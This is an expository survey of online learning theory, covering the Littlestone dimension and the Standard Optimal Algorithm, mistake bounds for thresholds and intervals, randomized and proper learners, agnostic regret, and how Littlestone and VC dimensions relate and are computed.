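Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) makes at most Ldim mistakes. It tracks the version space V. When a point x arrives, it splits V into V₀, the hypotheses that label x as 0, and V₁, those that label x as 1. It then predicts the label whose subset has the larger Littlestone dimension, counting an empty subset as having dimension −1. If the dimensions are equal, it predicts 0.

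Suppose V has dimension d. Then V₀ and V₁ cannot both have dimension d. If they did, we could build a Littlestone tree of depth d + 1 for V by putting x at the root, with a depth-d tree for V₀ below one edge and a depth-d tree for V₁ below the other. So whenever the algorithm errs, the part that survives has dimension at most d − 1, and in a tie this holds for both parts.

Each mistake thus lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one. The target always stays in the version space, so the dimension never drops below 0, and the algorithm makes at most Ldim mistakes. A correct prediction may leave the dimension unchanged, however many hypotheses it rules out, so the adversary can use such rounds to prolong the game but not to cause more mistakes.

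### Eight thresholds on seven points

The points are 1 to 7, and the hypotheses are the thresholds with cut-offs 1 to 8. The version space is always a run of consecutive cut-offs. The adversary chooses where to split the run in two by choosing which point to show. The smaller part holds at most half of the cut-offs, so a run of c cut-offs has Littlestone dimension log₂ c, rounded down, which is 3 for eight cut-offs.

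The adversary forces three mistakes by always splitting the run in the middle:

| Round | Point | Cut-offs left if the label is 1 | Cut-offs left if the label is 0 | SOA predicts | Revealed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only the cut-off 1 remains, so the learner knows the label of every point from then on.

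If the adversary starts with any other point, it cannot force a third mistake. For example, if it shows point 6 first, label 1 leaves six cut-offs, with dimension 2, and label 0 leaves two, with dimension 1, so SOA predicts 1. If that prediction is wrong, SOA can make only one more mistake. If it is right, SOA can make at most two mistakes afterwards, so the total is at most two in both cases.

### Counting hypotheses instead of measuring trees

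The halving algorithm is an older and simpler learner for finite classes. It predicts the majority label among the hypotheses in the version space. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those hypotheses, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For the eight thresholds, this bound is also 3.

Halving and SOA can disagree even on thresholds. Suppose cut-offs 1 to 5 remain and point 3 arrives. Three cut-offs label it 1 and two label it 0, so Halving predicts 1. Both sets of cut-offs have Littlestone dimension 1, so SOA breaks the tie by predicting 0. Neither prediction is worse here, but in some classes following the majority can lead to more mistakes than necessary.

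Suppose H has 17 hypotheses. Eight of them label a special point 1 and together produce every labeling of three further points. The other nine label the special point 0, and each labels a different one of nine other points 1. All remaining labels are 0. Halving predicts 0 at the special point because nine of the 17 hypotheses give it that label. If the true label is 1, this is a mistake, and the adversary can then force three more on the three further points, for a total of four.

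SOA predicts 1 at the special point, because the eight hypotheses that label it 1 have dimension 3 and the nine that label it 0 have dimension 1. If this prediction is wrong, SOA makes at most one more mistake. The whole class has dimension 3, so SOA never makes more than three mistakes. Halving also needs a finite class, whereas some infinite classes have a small Littlestone dimension.

### Exact values for intervals

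SOA has to compute Littlestone dimensions in every round, which is hard in general. For a class given as a table of labels, Frances and Litman showed that computing the Littlestone dimension is at least as hard as computing the VC dimension. A general method runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly the size of the table raised to a power that grows like the logarithm of that size.

For particular classes a formula can replace the computation, but very few exact formulas are known. Even for intervals on m points, the mistake bound was known only up to constant factors until November 2026, when Daga and Ramu determined it exactly in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026).

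The natural learner for intervals predicts 0 until it sees a point with label 1, then runs a binary search for each end of the interval. On seven points, the adversary shows point 4 and reveals label 1, so the learner makes its first mistake. The left end can now be any of the points 1 to 4, and the right end any of 4 to 7. Each search is a threshold problem with four possibilities, so the adversary can force two mistakes in each, for a total of five.

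The optimum on seven points is 4. To see this, think of a run of g neighboring unlabeled points as a rod of length g + 1. When the adversary shows the i-th point of the run, it cuts the rod into pieces of length i and g + 1 − i. If the label is 1, these lengths are the numbers of possible left and right ends, and the adversary can force exactly ⌊log₂ i⌋ + ⌊log₂(g + 1 − i)⌋ more mistakes. If the label is 0, the adversary can go on to cut one of the pieces.

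To force five mistakes, the adversary needs a first cut that leaves four more mistakes if the label is 1. On a rod of length 8, only the cut 4 + 4 does this, leaving 2 + 2. The second cut must leave three more, but cutting a piece of length 4 leaves at most 1 + 1, so the adversary cannot force five mistakes. To force four, successive cuts must leave at least three, two, one and zero more. The adversary achieves this by cutting 8 into 4 + 4, each 4 into 2 + 2, and then a 2 into 1 + 1.

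An optimal learner therefore has to predict 1 when point 4 arrives first. If that prediction is wrong, the interval lies within points 1 to 3 or within points 5 to 7, or is empty. Only 13 hypotheses remain, so by the halving bound the learner makes at most three more mistakes.

For general m, the adversary can force 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 mistakes once m + 1 reaches 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14 or 20, respectively. After that, each threshold is twice the one two places before it, so doubling m + 1 adds two mistakes, one for each end of the interval. For unions of up to j intervals, doubling eventually adds 2j mistakes. These formulas have proofs checked in Lean.

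| Points | Optimum (Ldim) | Wait, then search | log₂ of the number of intervals, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4,095 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

The VC dimension is 2 in every row. Waiting and then searching leads to at most one extra mistake, which occurs for 50,847 of the 99,999 values of m below 100,000.

The optimal learner that Daga and Ramu constructed takes time of order log m per round. It is optimal only against an adversary. When the target was a random interval on 4,095 points and the points came in random order, it made 10.96 mistakes on average, while the natural learner made 8.04. Predicting 1 early limits mistakes in the worst case, but it is usually wrong when the target interval is short or the points arrive in random order.

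### Programs that generate text

Because the theorem is exact, a bound on a class's Littlestone dimension also bounds the number of mistakes. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) applies this to predicting the last of M tokens generated one by one by an unknown rule, when an adversary chooses the prompts.

If the class of rules has Littlestone dimension d and the learner sees only the correct last token after each round, the optimal mistake bound is at most of order d log(dM). Some classes need a bound of order d log M, and with d = 1 essentially every growth rate in M between constant and logarithmic occurs. The linear growth in M that can occur with random examples therefore requires a class with infinite Littlestone dimension, since the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension.

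If the adversary must also reveal the intermediate tokens, the mistake bound is at most d, the Littlestone dimension of the original next-token rules, regardless of M. In a tree shattered by the class of full texts, each node is a prompt, and its two edges carry different M-token texts. At the first position where the texts differ, the rule has read the same string in both cases but produced different tokens. Replacing each prompt with that string gives a shattered tree of the same depth for the original rules, so the class of full texts has Littlestone dimension at most d.

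A learner that makes at most d mistakes on any sequence also makes at most d mistakes on n random examples, so the predictors it uses along the way have an average expected error of at most d/n. A standard conversion then gives a PAC learner that needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, regardless of M.

### Learners that toss coins

In each round, a randomized learner announces a probability p of predicting 1. The adversary sees p, but not the resulting prediction, before revealing the label. The expected number of mistakes is p if the label is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1.

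Randomizing the learner's predictions can't reduce the expected number of mistakes by more than half. If the adversary walks down a complete Littlestone tree of depth Ldim and chooses every label by a fair coin flip, any learner errs with probability 1/2 in each round, so it makes Ldim/2 mistakes in expectation. The optimum for randomized learners therefore lies between Ldim/2 and Ldim. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that it equals the randomized Littlestone dimension.

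The randomized Littlestone dimension, RL, uses trees whose branches can have different lengths, provided that each branch has a hypothesis in H that realizes it. A random walk starts at the root and takes either edge with probability 1/2 until it reaches a leaf. RL is half the largest expected length of such a walk over all these trees. Ldim is the largest possible length of the shortest branch in such a tree. Both are suprema if no tree attains the maximum.

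The adversary achieves RL by following the random walk. The matching learner, RandSOA, chooses p so that both labels lead to the same total of expected mistakes now and possible mistakes later:

p + RL(V₀) = (1 − p) + RL(V₁).

If the two dimensions differ by more than 1, no probability solves this equation, and the learner predicts the label with the larger dimension with probability 1. Otherwise both sides equal (1 + RL(V₀) + RL(V₁))/2, which is at most RL(V) because placing x above the best trees for V₀ and V₁ gives a tree for V. The expected mistakes so far plus the remaining dimension therefore never exceed the initial RL.

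The class in which each hypothesis gives label 1 to exactly one of four points has Ldim 1. The longest random walk goes through the points one by one and stops at the first label 1, which gives RL = 7/8. RandSOA predicts 1 with probability 1/8 at the first point, 1/4 at the second and 1/2 at the third. Its expected number of mistakes is 7/8 if the first point has label 1, 1/8 + 3/4 = 7/8 if the second does, and 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 7/8 otherwise.

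With n points instead of four, RL is 1 − 2^(−(n−1)), so randomization hardly helps for large n. For the eight thresholds, RL is 3/2, half of Ldim. Randomization also nearly halves the number of mistakes for intervals. On 4,095 points, Daga and Ramu place the optimum for randomized learners between 11.37 and 12 expected mistakes, compared with 22 for deterministic ones.

When RL is large, the adversary can force nearly RL expected mistakes within about 2RL rounds, so even the best learner does little better than guessing during those rounds.

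### Learners that must predict with members of H

In each round, SOA implicitly assigns a label to every point, and the resulting function usually lies outside H. A proper learner has to choose a member of H before it sees the next point. (If it saw the point first, the restriction would mean nothing, because it could pick any hypothesis with the label it wants.)

Requiring a deterministic learner to predict with a hypothesis from the class can greatly increase its mistakes. Suppose there are infinitely many points and each hypothesis gives label 1 to exactly one of them. Whichever hypothesis the learner chooses, the adversary shows the point that hypothesis labels 1 and reveals label 0. The learner errs in all T rounds, although Ldim is 1 and a learner that predicts 0 until it sees a label 1 errs at most once.

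A proper learner therefore has to choose its hypothesis at random. In *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (September 2026), Chase and Mehalel proved that such a learner can keep its expected number of mistakes to order Ldim · log T for every class, and that some classes require this many. The best earlier upper bound, by Daskalakis and Golowich, had log⁶ T in place of log T.

The same class, now with n = T/ln T points, shows where the logarithm comes from. The adversary always reveals label 0. A learner that chooses uniformly among all n hypotheses in every round errs with probability 1/n each time, which adds up to T/n = ln T. A learner that discards hypotheses as the adversary refutes them errs with probability 1/n, then 1/(n − 1), and so on up to 1/2, which adds up to about ln n. With 1,000 rounds and 145 points, the first learner makes about 6.9 expected mistakes and the second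 about 4.6. Chase and Mehalel show that no mixture of the two strategies removes the logarithm either.

For the upper bound, the learner looks for a distribution over the version space that, at every point, disagrees with SOA's label with probability at most 2/T. If such a distribution exists, the learner predicts with it. Rounds in which SOA's label is right then add at most 2 expected mistakes in total, and each round in which it is wrong lowers the Littlestone dimension of the version space.

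If no such distribution exists, a minimax argument gives a list of at most T³ points such that every remaining hypothesis disagrees with SOA on at least one of them. The target could disagree on any of these points, so the learner splits into copies, one for each point. Each copy keeps only the hypotheses that disagree with SOA on its point. Those hypotheses give the point the label that SOA rejected, so each copy's version space has a lower Littlestone dimension.

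The copies may split again, but at most Ldim times, so their number never exceeds T^(3·Ldim). Hedge, a standard method for combining predictors, has a loss on the order of the best copy's mistakes plus the logarithm of the number of copies, which is at most 3 · Ldim · ln T.

Similarly, for some classes every proper PAC learner needs more examples by a factor of log(1/ε). But a deterministic proper PAC learner always works if the VC dimension is finite, because it sees its examples before it has to choose a hypothesis.

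### Regret on agnostic data

No finite mistake bound holds on agnostic data, because the labels may be pure noise. Theorists instead measure regret, the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best hypothesis in H on the same sequence. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

Thomas Cover noted in 1965 that no deterministic learner can guarantee sublinear regret, even if H contains only the constant 0 and the constant 1. The adversary can make every prediction wrong, while one of the two constants is right in at least half of the T rounds, so the regret is at least T/2. The learner therefore has to randomize, and the adversary has to fix each label before it sees the learner's random choice.

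Let d be the Littlestone dimension of H. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David et al., 2009) shows that an adversary can force every learner to have regret of at least √(dT/8) over T rounds. The adversary walks down a shattered tree of depth d, showing each point on its path T/d times and choosing every label by a fair coin toss. After each block of tosses, it follows the edge that matches the majority label. The learner is wrong in half of the rounds on average. Some hypothesis agrees with the majority in every block, and in a block of b tosses, the number of majority labels exceeds b/2 by at least √(b/8) on average. With b = T/d, these excesses sum to at least √(dT/8) over the d blocks.

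The proof of the upper bound uses a method for following the advice of N experts. Each expert starts with the same weight, and the learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the weight on experts that predict 1. After each round, the learner multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a constant factor below 1. With the right factor, the regret against the best expert over T rounds is at most √(½ T ln N).

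If H is finite, every hypothesis can serve as an expert. If it is infinite, Ben-David and colleagues build a finite set of experts that can imitate any hypothesis on any sequence. Each expert runs its own copy of SOA but reverses SOA's prediction in a fixed set of at most d rounds. After every round, the expert updates its version space as if its own prediction had been correct, ignoring the true label.

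If any hypothesis h in H labeled the sequence, SOA would err in at most d rounds. The expert whose list consists of exactly those rounds predicts the same label as h in every round. Some expert therefore matches the best hypothesis in H, so a learner with small regret against the experts also has small regret against H.

There is one expert for each way to choose at most d of the T rounds, so there are at most (eT/d)^d experts. This is the same count as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma, with rounds in place of points. The regret bound is therefore about √(½ d T ln T), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order √(ln T).

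For a class of Littlestone dimension 3 and 10,000 rounds, there are about 167 billion experts, and the upper bound on regret is 359 mistakes. The lower bound is 61. If the class consists of only eight thresholds, using them directly as experts reduces the upper bound to 102. This isn't possible for an infinite class of dimension 3, so its upper bound remains 359.

When the noise is random rather than adversarial, the learner can do much better. Suppose that a hypothesis in H determines the correct labels, and each label the learner sees is wrong independently with probability at most γ < 1/2. Ben-David and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes, counted against the correct labels, is at most d ln T/(1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))). At γ = 1/4 this is about 7.5 · d ln T, so the learner's error rate goes to zero even though a quarter of the labels it learns from may be wrong.

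### When the best hypothesis makes few mistakes

The √T term is larger than necessary when some hypothesis fits almost all of the data. Filmus and colleagues let k be the number of mistakes that the best hypothesis makes, and extended their definition to trees in which each branch may disagree with its hypothesis at up to k points. The optimal expected number of mistakes is exactly half the largest expected length of a random walk down such a tree. With d = Ldim, this optimum is k plus a regret of order √(kd) + d. At k = 0 the regret has the same order as the realizable bound, and since k is at most T, the regret is always at most of order √(dT) + d.

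For two hypotheses that always disagree, the optimal randomized learner makes k + (k + 1/2) · C(2k, k)/4^k expected mistakes, where k is the number of mistakes the better hypothesis makes. If k is 100, this is about 105.7, however long the sequence is. An adversary can force a deterministic learner into about 2k mistakes, as Cover's argument suggests.

These bounds assume that the learner knows k. Filmus and colleagues also describe a learner that does not, and it pays only slightly more.

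### Removing the logarithm

The main open question of the 2009 paper was whether the factor √(ln T) is necessary. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that it is not, and that the optimal regret is of order √(dT).

Their proof uses a coloring game. An adversary shows T points one at a time, and a fair coin toss colors each one red or blue as soon as it appears. The adversary wants some hypothesis in H to assign label 1 to points that are mostly one color. The largest imbalance over H, averaged over the coin tosses, is called the sequential Rademacher complexity, and Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari had shown that it bounds the optimal regret up to a constant factor.

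For a single expert, the imbalance is typically of order √T. Bounding the imbalance of all N experts at once raises this to √(T ln N). With the experts of Ben-David and colleagues, ln N is about d ln T, so the bound becomes about √(dT ln T).

In the statistical setting, chaining removes a similar logarithm. To use it here, one would want, for each accuracy ε, a much shorter list of about (1/ε)^d experts such that every hypothesis agrees with one of them in all but εT rounds. Moving from one accuracy to the next finer one would then change the labels in at most about εT rounds and the imbalance by at most about √(εT · d ln(1/ε)). If ε halves at every step, these bounds add up to a constant multiple of √(dT).

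Alon and colleagues left open whether such short lists exist. Instead, they found a probability distribution over experts. For every hypothesis and every sequence, an expert drawn from it agrees with the hypothesis in all but εT rounds with probability at least (cε)^d, for some constant c. This lower bound does not depend on T.

Each random expert is a lazy copy of SOA that updates its version space only in d/ε randomly chosen rounds. It flips its prediction in at most d of those rounds, also chosen at random. For any hypothesis h, some choice of flips makes the expert agree with h in all the chosen rounds. That expert usually agrees with h in almost all rounds, because a lazy learner that often disagreed with h would very likely do so in more than d of the chosen rounds.

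The argument no longer needs every expert to have a small imbalance. It only needs the experts with a large imbalance to have total probability below (cε)^d. The experts close to h have total probability at least (cε)^d, so at least one of them has a small imbalance.

The same bound gives an adversarial version of uniform convergence. Suppose a sampler keeps some of the items in a stream, and an adversary chooses each new item after seeing which earlier ones the sampler kept. The goal is for the sample to match, within ε, the fraction of the whole stream that falls in each set of a given family. Alon and colleagues show that a sample whose size doesn't depend on the length of the stream can do this exactly when the family has finite Littlestone dimension d. A random sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² items then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the formula for agnostic PAC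 learning with Ldim in place of VC. Finite VC dimension is not enough, since Ben-Eliezer and Yogev had already shown that sampling can fail against such an adversary for thresholds, whose VC dimension is 1.

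## How far apart can the two dimensions be?

Every class H satisfies VC ≤ Ldim ≤ log₂|H|. Each inequality can be an equality, and each can have 1 on the left and infinity on the right. Whenever VC is finite and Ldim is infinite, it is because H contains hypotheses that behave like thresholds on a line, which let an adversary run a binary search.

### The inequalities and some classes

If H shatters d points, putting the i-th point at every node on level i gives a shattered Littlestone tree of depth d, so VC ≤ Ldim. A shattered tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path needs a different hypothesis, so Ldim ≤ log₂|H|.

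| Class | VC | Ldim | log₂\|H\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelings of d points | d | d | d |
| Label 1 on exactly one of n points (n ≥ 2) | 1 | 1 | log₂ n |
| Label 1 on exactly one point of an infinite set | 1 | 1 | ∞ |
| c different thresholds on a line (c ≥ 2) | 1 | ⌊log₂ c⌋ | log₂ c |
| All thresholds on [0, 1] | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Half-spaces in k-dimensional space | k + 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Half-spaces restricted to bit strings of length k | k + 1 | order k² | order k² |
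| Linear subspaces of dimension at most d in a larger real space | d | d | ∞ |

In the last class, each hypothesis gives label 1 to the vectors in one subspace. Moran and Yan prove that both dimensions equal d. Any d linearly independent vectors form a shattered set, because the span of any subset of them leaves out the others. For the upper bound, a learner can predict 1 exactly on the span of the vectors it has already seen with label 1. That span always lies inside the target subspace, so the learner errs only when a vector outside the span has label 1. Each mistake adds a dimension to the span, which can happen at most d times.

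The VC dimension v and the Littlestone dimension ℓ can be any whole numbers with 1 ≤ v ≤ ℓ. To build a class with these dimensions, let H combine every labeling of v − 1 points with each of 2^(ℓ−v+1) thresholds on a separate set of points. For example, one freely labeled point and 512 thresholds give a class of 1,024 hypotheses with VC = 2 and Ldim = 10. An adversary can force v − 1 mistakes on the freely labeled points and then ℓ − v + 1 on the threshold points, for a total of ℓ. It can't force more by mixing the two sets, because *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (Hatami and Lalov, 2026) shows that when the points are split into two sets, the Littlestone dimension of the whole class is at most the sum of the Littlestone dimensions on each set.

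### Binary search on a line

For thresholds on [0, 1], the adversary can always show the midpoint of the interval of possible cut-offs. Each answer halves this interval but leaves infinitely many cut-offs in it, so shattered trees of every depth exist and Ldim is infinite.

Random points rarely land in the interval where the cut-off could still be. After n random examples, the one-inclusion learner has expected error at most VC/(n + 1), which here is 1/(n + 1), so its expected number of mistakes over a million random rounds is at most about 14.4. An adversary can make a deterministic learner err in all million rounds.

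Half-spaces in any finite number of dimensions also have finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension. Those whose boundaries are perpendicular to a given line act as thresholds on that line, and thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

Some infinite geometric classes don't allow such a search. One example is the class of lines through the origin in the plane. A nonzero vector labeled 1 identifies the line, while a label of 0 rules out only one line. The adversary therefore can't choose a point that leaves many lines possible under both labels.

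An infinite gap also requires infinitely many points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with finite VC dimension produces at most (m + 1)^VC labelings of m points, so on m points

Ldim ≤ VC · log₂(m + 1).

If a computer stores each number in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 points, and thresholds on them have Ldim at most 64. The number of mistakes an adversary can force grows with the precision of the numbers, while the number of random examples needed to learn does not.

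There are 2^k bit strings of length k, so for half-spaces on these strings the inequality gives an upper bound of about k(k + 1) on the Littlestone dimension. The true value is also of order k². Doron-Arad and colleagues show that it stays of this order when such a half-space generates text bit by bit and the learner predicts the last bit, however long the text. Their lower bound uses strings that end in the bits 10. They choose the weights of the last two positions so that the first generated bit equals the output of an ordinary half-space on the rest of the string, and every later bit repeats it. Any strategy that forces mistakes on ordinary half-spaces therefore also works here, even if the learner sees all the intermediate bits.

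### From mistake bounds to random examples

A class is online learnable if a learner can guarantee a finite mistake bound, which requires finite Ldim. It is PAC learnable exactly when VC is finite. Since VC ≤ Ldim, every online learnable class is PAC learnable. An online learner can also be turned directly into a PAC learner, a conversion Doron-Arad and colleagues credit to a 1989 paper by Littlestone.

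An online learner's state determines a predictor, which is the label it would give to each point. Suppose the learner makes at most d mistakes, as SOA does with d = Ldim, and we run it on n random examples, changing its state only after a mistake. The mistake bound still holds because the examples it got wrong form a realizable sequence by themselves. The run therefore produces at most d + 1 different predictors.

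If every predictor in the list had error above ε/4, the learner would err with probability above ε/4 in each round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, so it would make more than εn/4 mistakes on average. But it never makes more than d mistakes. If n is a large enough multiple of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the probability of so few mistakes is below δ/2. So with probability at least 1 − δ/2, at least one predictor in the list has error at most ε/4.

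To find a good one, the learner tests the whole list on fresh examples and outputs the predictor with the fewest errors. On the order of (log(d + 1) + log(1/δ))/ε fresh examples are enough to separate a predictor with error ε/4 from one with error above ε. With d = Ldim, the total is of order

(Ldim + log(1/δ))/ε.

For two labels, Hanneke's 2016 theorem gives the same formula with VC in place of Ldim, so the conversion never gives a bound of better order. The conversion does yield a simple algorithm, and it also works for more than two labels, where the VC dimension is not defined.

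A class with finite VC dimension can have infinite Littlestone dimension. For example, thresholds on [0, 1] are PAC learnable with on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples, but no learner has a finite mistake bound for them.

### Threshold patterns inside other classes

Thresholds on a line are more than a convenient counterexample. The threshold dimension of H, written tdim, is the largest k for which there are points x₁, …, x_k and hypotheses h₁, …, h_k in H with

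h_i(x_j) = 1 exactly when i ≤ j.

If there is no largest k, tdim is infinite. The points need not lie on a line, and the hypotheses can take any values on other points. For example, the class of four thresholds on three points has tdim 3.

For every class with positive finite Littlestone dimension,

⌊log₂ Ldim⌋ ≤ tdim ≤ 2^(Ldim+1) − 1.

These bounds come from model theory, the branch of logic that studies mathematical structures through the formulas that describe them. Saharon Shelah proved that one of the two quantities is finite exactly when the other is, and Wilfrid Hodges made the relation quantitative in 1981, seven years before Littlestone's paper on mistake bounds.

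The right-hand inequality also follows from binary search, and Hatami and Lalov give a short proof. Given k thresholds, let m = ⌊k/2⌋ and put x_m at the root. Label 1 leaves h₁, …, h_m and label 0 leaves h_(m+1), …, h_k. Each group is a threshold pattern on its own points and has at least m hypotheses, so the same step can be repeated in each. This gives a Littlestone tree of depth ⌊log₂ k⌋. So k must be less than 2^(Ldim+1), since otherwise the tree would be deeper than Ldim. The bound is tight for some classes, such as seven thresholds on seven points, which have Ldim 2 and tdim 7.

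To prove the left-hand inequality, we need to find thresholds in an arbitrary Littlestone tree. We first show that if every node of a complete binary tree of depth p + q − 1 is red or blue, the tree contains a red tree of depth p or a blue tree of depth q. (A contained tree may skip levels, but each step from a node must start along the edge with the matching label.) The proof is by induction. Suppose the root is red. If either subtree contains a blue tree of depth q, we are done. Otherwise both contain a red tree of depth p − 1, and the root joins them into a red tree of depth p. The argument for a blue root is the same with the colors swapped.

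Given a Littlestone tree of depth 2p − 1 and any hypothesis h in H, we can color each node by the label that h gives its point. The tree contains a smaller tree of depth p, with root x, on which h is constant. If the constant is 1, we move down from x along the edge labeled 0. Every hypothesis that realizes a path below this edge labels x as 0, while h labels x and all the points below it as 1. So h and x fit at the front of any threshold pattern further down. If the constant is 0, we move down the edge labeled 1 instead, and h and x fit at the end.

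Both placements work if the pattern always has one more hypothesis than points, so the construction starts at the bottom with a single hypothesis and no points. Each step reduces a tree of depth 2p − 1 to one of depth p − 1. A tree of depth 2^k − 1 therefore gives k points and k + 1 hypotheses, and dropping one hypothesis leaves k thresholds.

Ldim is infinite exactly when H contains threshold patterns of every finite length. Every class that is PAC learnable but not online learnable therefore contains these patterns. The lower bounds for private learning also rely on them.

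The threshold dimension determines Ldim only roughly, because the bound in each direction is exponential. If tdim is 7, the argument above shows only that Ldim is between 2 and 254. The class of seven thresholds on seven points has Ldim 2, and the class of all labelings of seven points, which also has tdim 7, has Ldim 7.

### Swapping points and hypotheses

One can write H as a table with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each point. Transposing the table turns each point x into a function that maps each hypothesis h to h(x). These functions form the dual class H*. The VC and Littlestone dimensions of H* are called the dual dimensions of H, written VC* and Ldim*.

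Patrice Assouad proved in 1983 that VC* ≤ 2^(VC+1) − 1. Suppose H contains 2^k hypotheses such that, for every way of assigning them labels, some point receives exactly those labels from them. We can name these hypotheses by the 2^k strings of k bits. For each position i, there is then a point x_i that each hypothesis labels with the i-th bit of its name. For example, the hypothesis named 0110… labels x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ as 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. Every string names a hypothesis, so H shatters x₁, …, x_k. If VC* were at least 2^(VC+1), H would therefore shatter VC + 1 points, which contradicts the definition of VC. Some classes reach Assouad's bound.

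The dual VC dimension affects learning whenever an algorithm samples hypotheses instead of points, as the compression scheme of Moran and Yehudayoff does. It also appears in a bound by Hanneke and colleagues on the number of examples needed to learn a text generator when the examples show every intermediate token. Their bound is proportional to VC · VC*. Doron-Arad and colleagues replaced this product with Ldim, which is sometimes smaller. For example, if the class contains all hypotheses that give label 1 to at most eight points of an infinite set, VC and Ldim are both 8. Shattering k hypotheses in the dual class requires each of them to give label 1 to 2^(k−1) different points, so VC* is 4. The product is therefore 32, four times Ldim.

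For the Littlestone dimension, the threshold dimension gives a first bound. Turning the table on its side preserves threshold patterns, after reversing their order, so H and H* have the same tdim. Going from Ldim to tdim and from tdim to Ldim* costs an exponential each time. The resulting bound on Ldim is doubly exponential in Ldim*, and in 2024 Malliaris and Moran asked whether it was optimal. It is not: in November 2026, Hatami and Lalov proved that

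Ldim ≤ (3/2) · 9^(Ldim*).

With Ldim* = 3, the old argument gives an upper bound of 65,535 on Ldim, and the new one gives 1,093. Any upper bound on Ldim in terms of Ldim* must grow at least exponentially, because the class of all labelings of 2^d points has Ldim = 2^d and Ldim* = d. Its dual contains only 2^d functions, so Ldim* is at most d, and in fact equals d.

The proof uses the dual dimension of a set of points, which is the value of Ldim* when the table contains only those columns. If some hypothesis labels all of a set A as 0 and all of a set B as 1, and both sets have dual dimension at least m, their union has dual dimension at least m + 1. This is because that hypothesis can be the root of a dual tree, with the tree for A below one edge and the tree for B below the other.

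Each path in a Littlestone tree splits its points into those labeled 0 and those labeled 1. The main claim is that a deep enough tree has a path on which the dual dimensions of these two sets add up to at least j. Depth D_j is enough, where D₀ = 2 and D_(j+1) = 3D_j − 1.

To go from j to j + 1, we take a path R with sum j in the top D_j levels and a hypothesis h that realizes it. Below the end of R there is still a tree of depth 2D_j − 1. By the coloring argument, it contains a tree of depth D_j on which h gives every point the same label c, and this smaller tree has a path Q with sum at least j. We join R and Q into one path. If taking the larger of their dual dimensions on each side gives a total of at least j + 1, the step is complete. Otherwise, R and Q have the same dual dimension as each other on each side. Among the points that the joined path gives the label opposite to c, h gives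 the same opposite label to those from R but gives c to those from Q. So h separates the two groups, and their union has a dual dimension one higher than either group's.

Now let d = Ldim* and suppose H had a Littlestone tree of depth D_(2d). On some path, the dual dimensions of the two sides would sum to at least 2d. Neither can exceed d, so both equal d. The hypothesis that realizes the path separates the two sides, so their union has dual dimension d + 1, which contradicts Ldim* = d. Hence Ldim is at most D_(2d) − 1 = (3^(2d+1) − 1)/2, just below (3/2) · 9^d.

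ChatGPT generated this proof after Yuval Filmus gave it the first version of the paper, which had a weaker bound, with an exponent of order (Ldim*)². Hatami and Lalov checked the proof and rewrote it in their notation.

### Computing the dimensions from a table

Given the complete table of a finite class, with N entries, a computer can find the VC dimension by checking every set of up to log₂|H| points, since the dimension is at most log₂|H|. This takes time N^(O(log N)), which is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The search is still impractical for tables of moderate size. With 1,000 points and 1,000 hypotheses, the VC dimension is at most 9, and there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine points.

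A recursion also computes Ldim in quasi-polynomial time. It tests whether Ldim is at least d by trying every point at the root and checking whether the hypotheses that label the point 0 and those that label it 1 both have dimension at least d − 1. The recursion is at most log₂|H| levels deep, and each level multiplies the work by at most twice the number of points.

No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing either dimension. In 1996 Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the complexity class LOGNP, made up of problems with very short solutions, such as a set of log N points. They proved that computing VC is complete for it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for VC would give one for every problem in LOGNP. Frances and Litman reduced VC to Ldim, so Ldim is LOGNP-hard too. Neither problem is likely to be NP-hard, because every problem in NP would then have a quasi-polynomial-time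 algorithm.

Approximation is also hard under a stronger assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. Randomized ETH extends the hypothesis to algorithms that toss coins. Assuming randomized ETH, Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* that approximating VC within a factor of about 2 takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), which nearly matches the exhaustive search. They proved the same time bound for Ldim, but only for approximations within some constant factor close to 1.

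The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a table of size 2^(n^(1/2+o(1))). It first transforms the formula so that, if it is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates almost all of its constraints. It then divides the variables into about √n groups. Half of the points in the intended shattered set encode an assignment, one group at a time, and the other half encode which constraints to test. If the formula is satisfiable, the table has a shattered set of size 2r for some r. Otherwise, with high probability, no shattered set is much larger than r, because shattering needs exponentially many hypotheses, each with its own random test, and every assignment fails some of these tests.

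This construction does not work as is for Ldim, because an adversary could first show the points that select a test and then choose an assignment that passes only that test. To prevent this, Manurangsi and Rubinstein added a gadget that forces the points encoding the assignment to come first.
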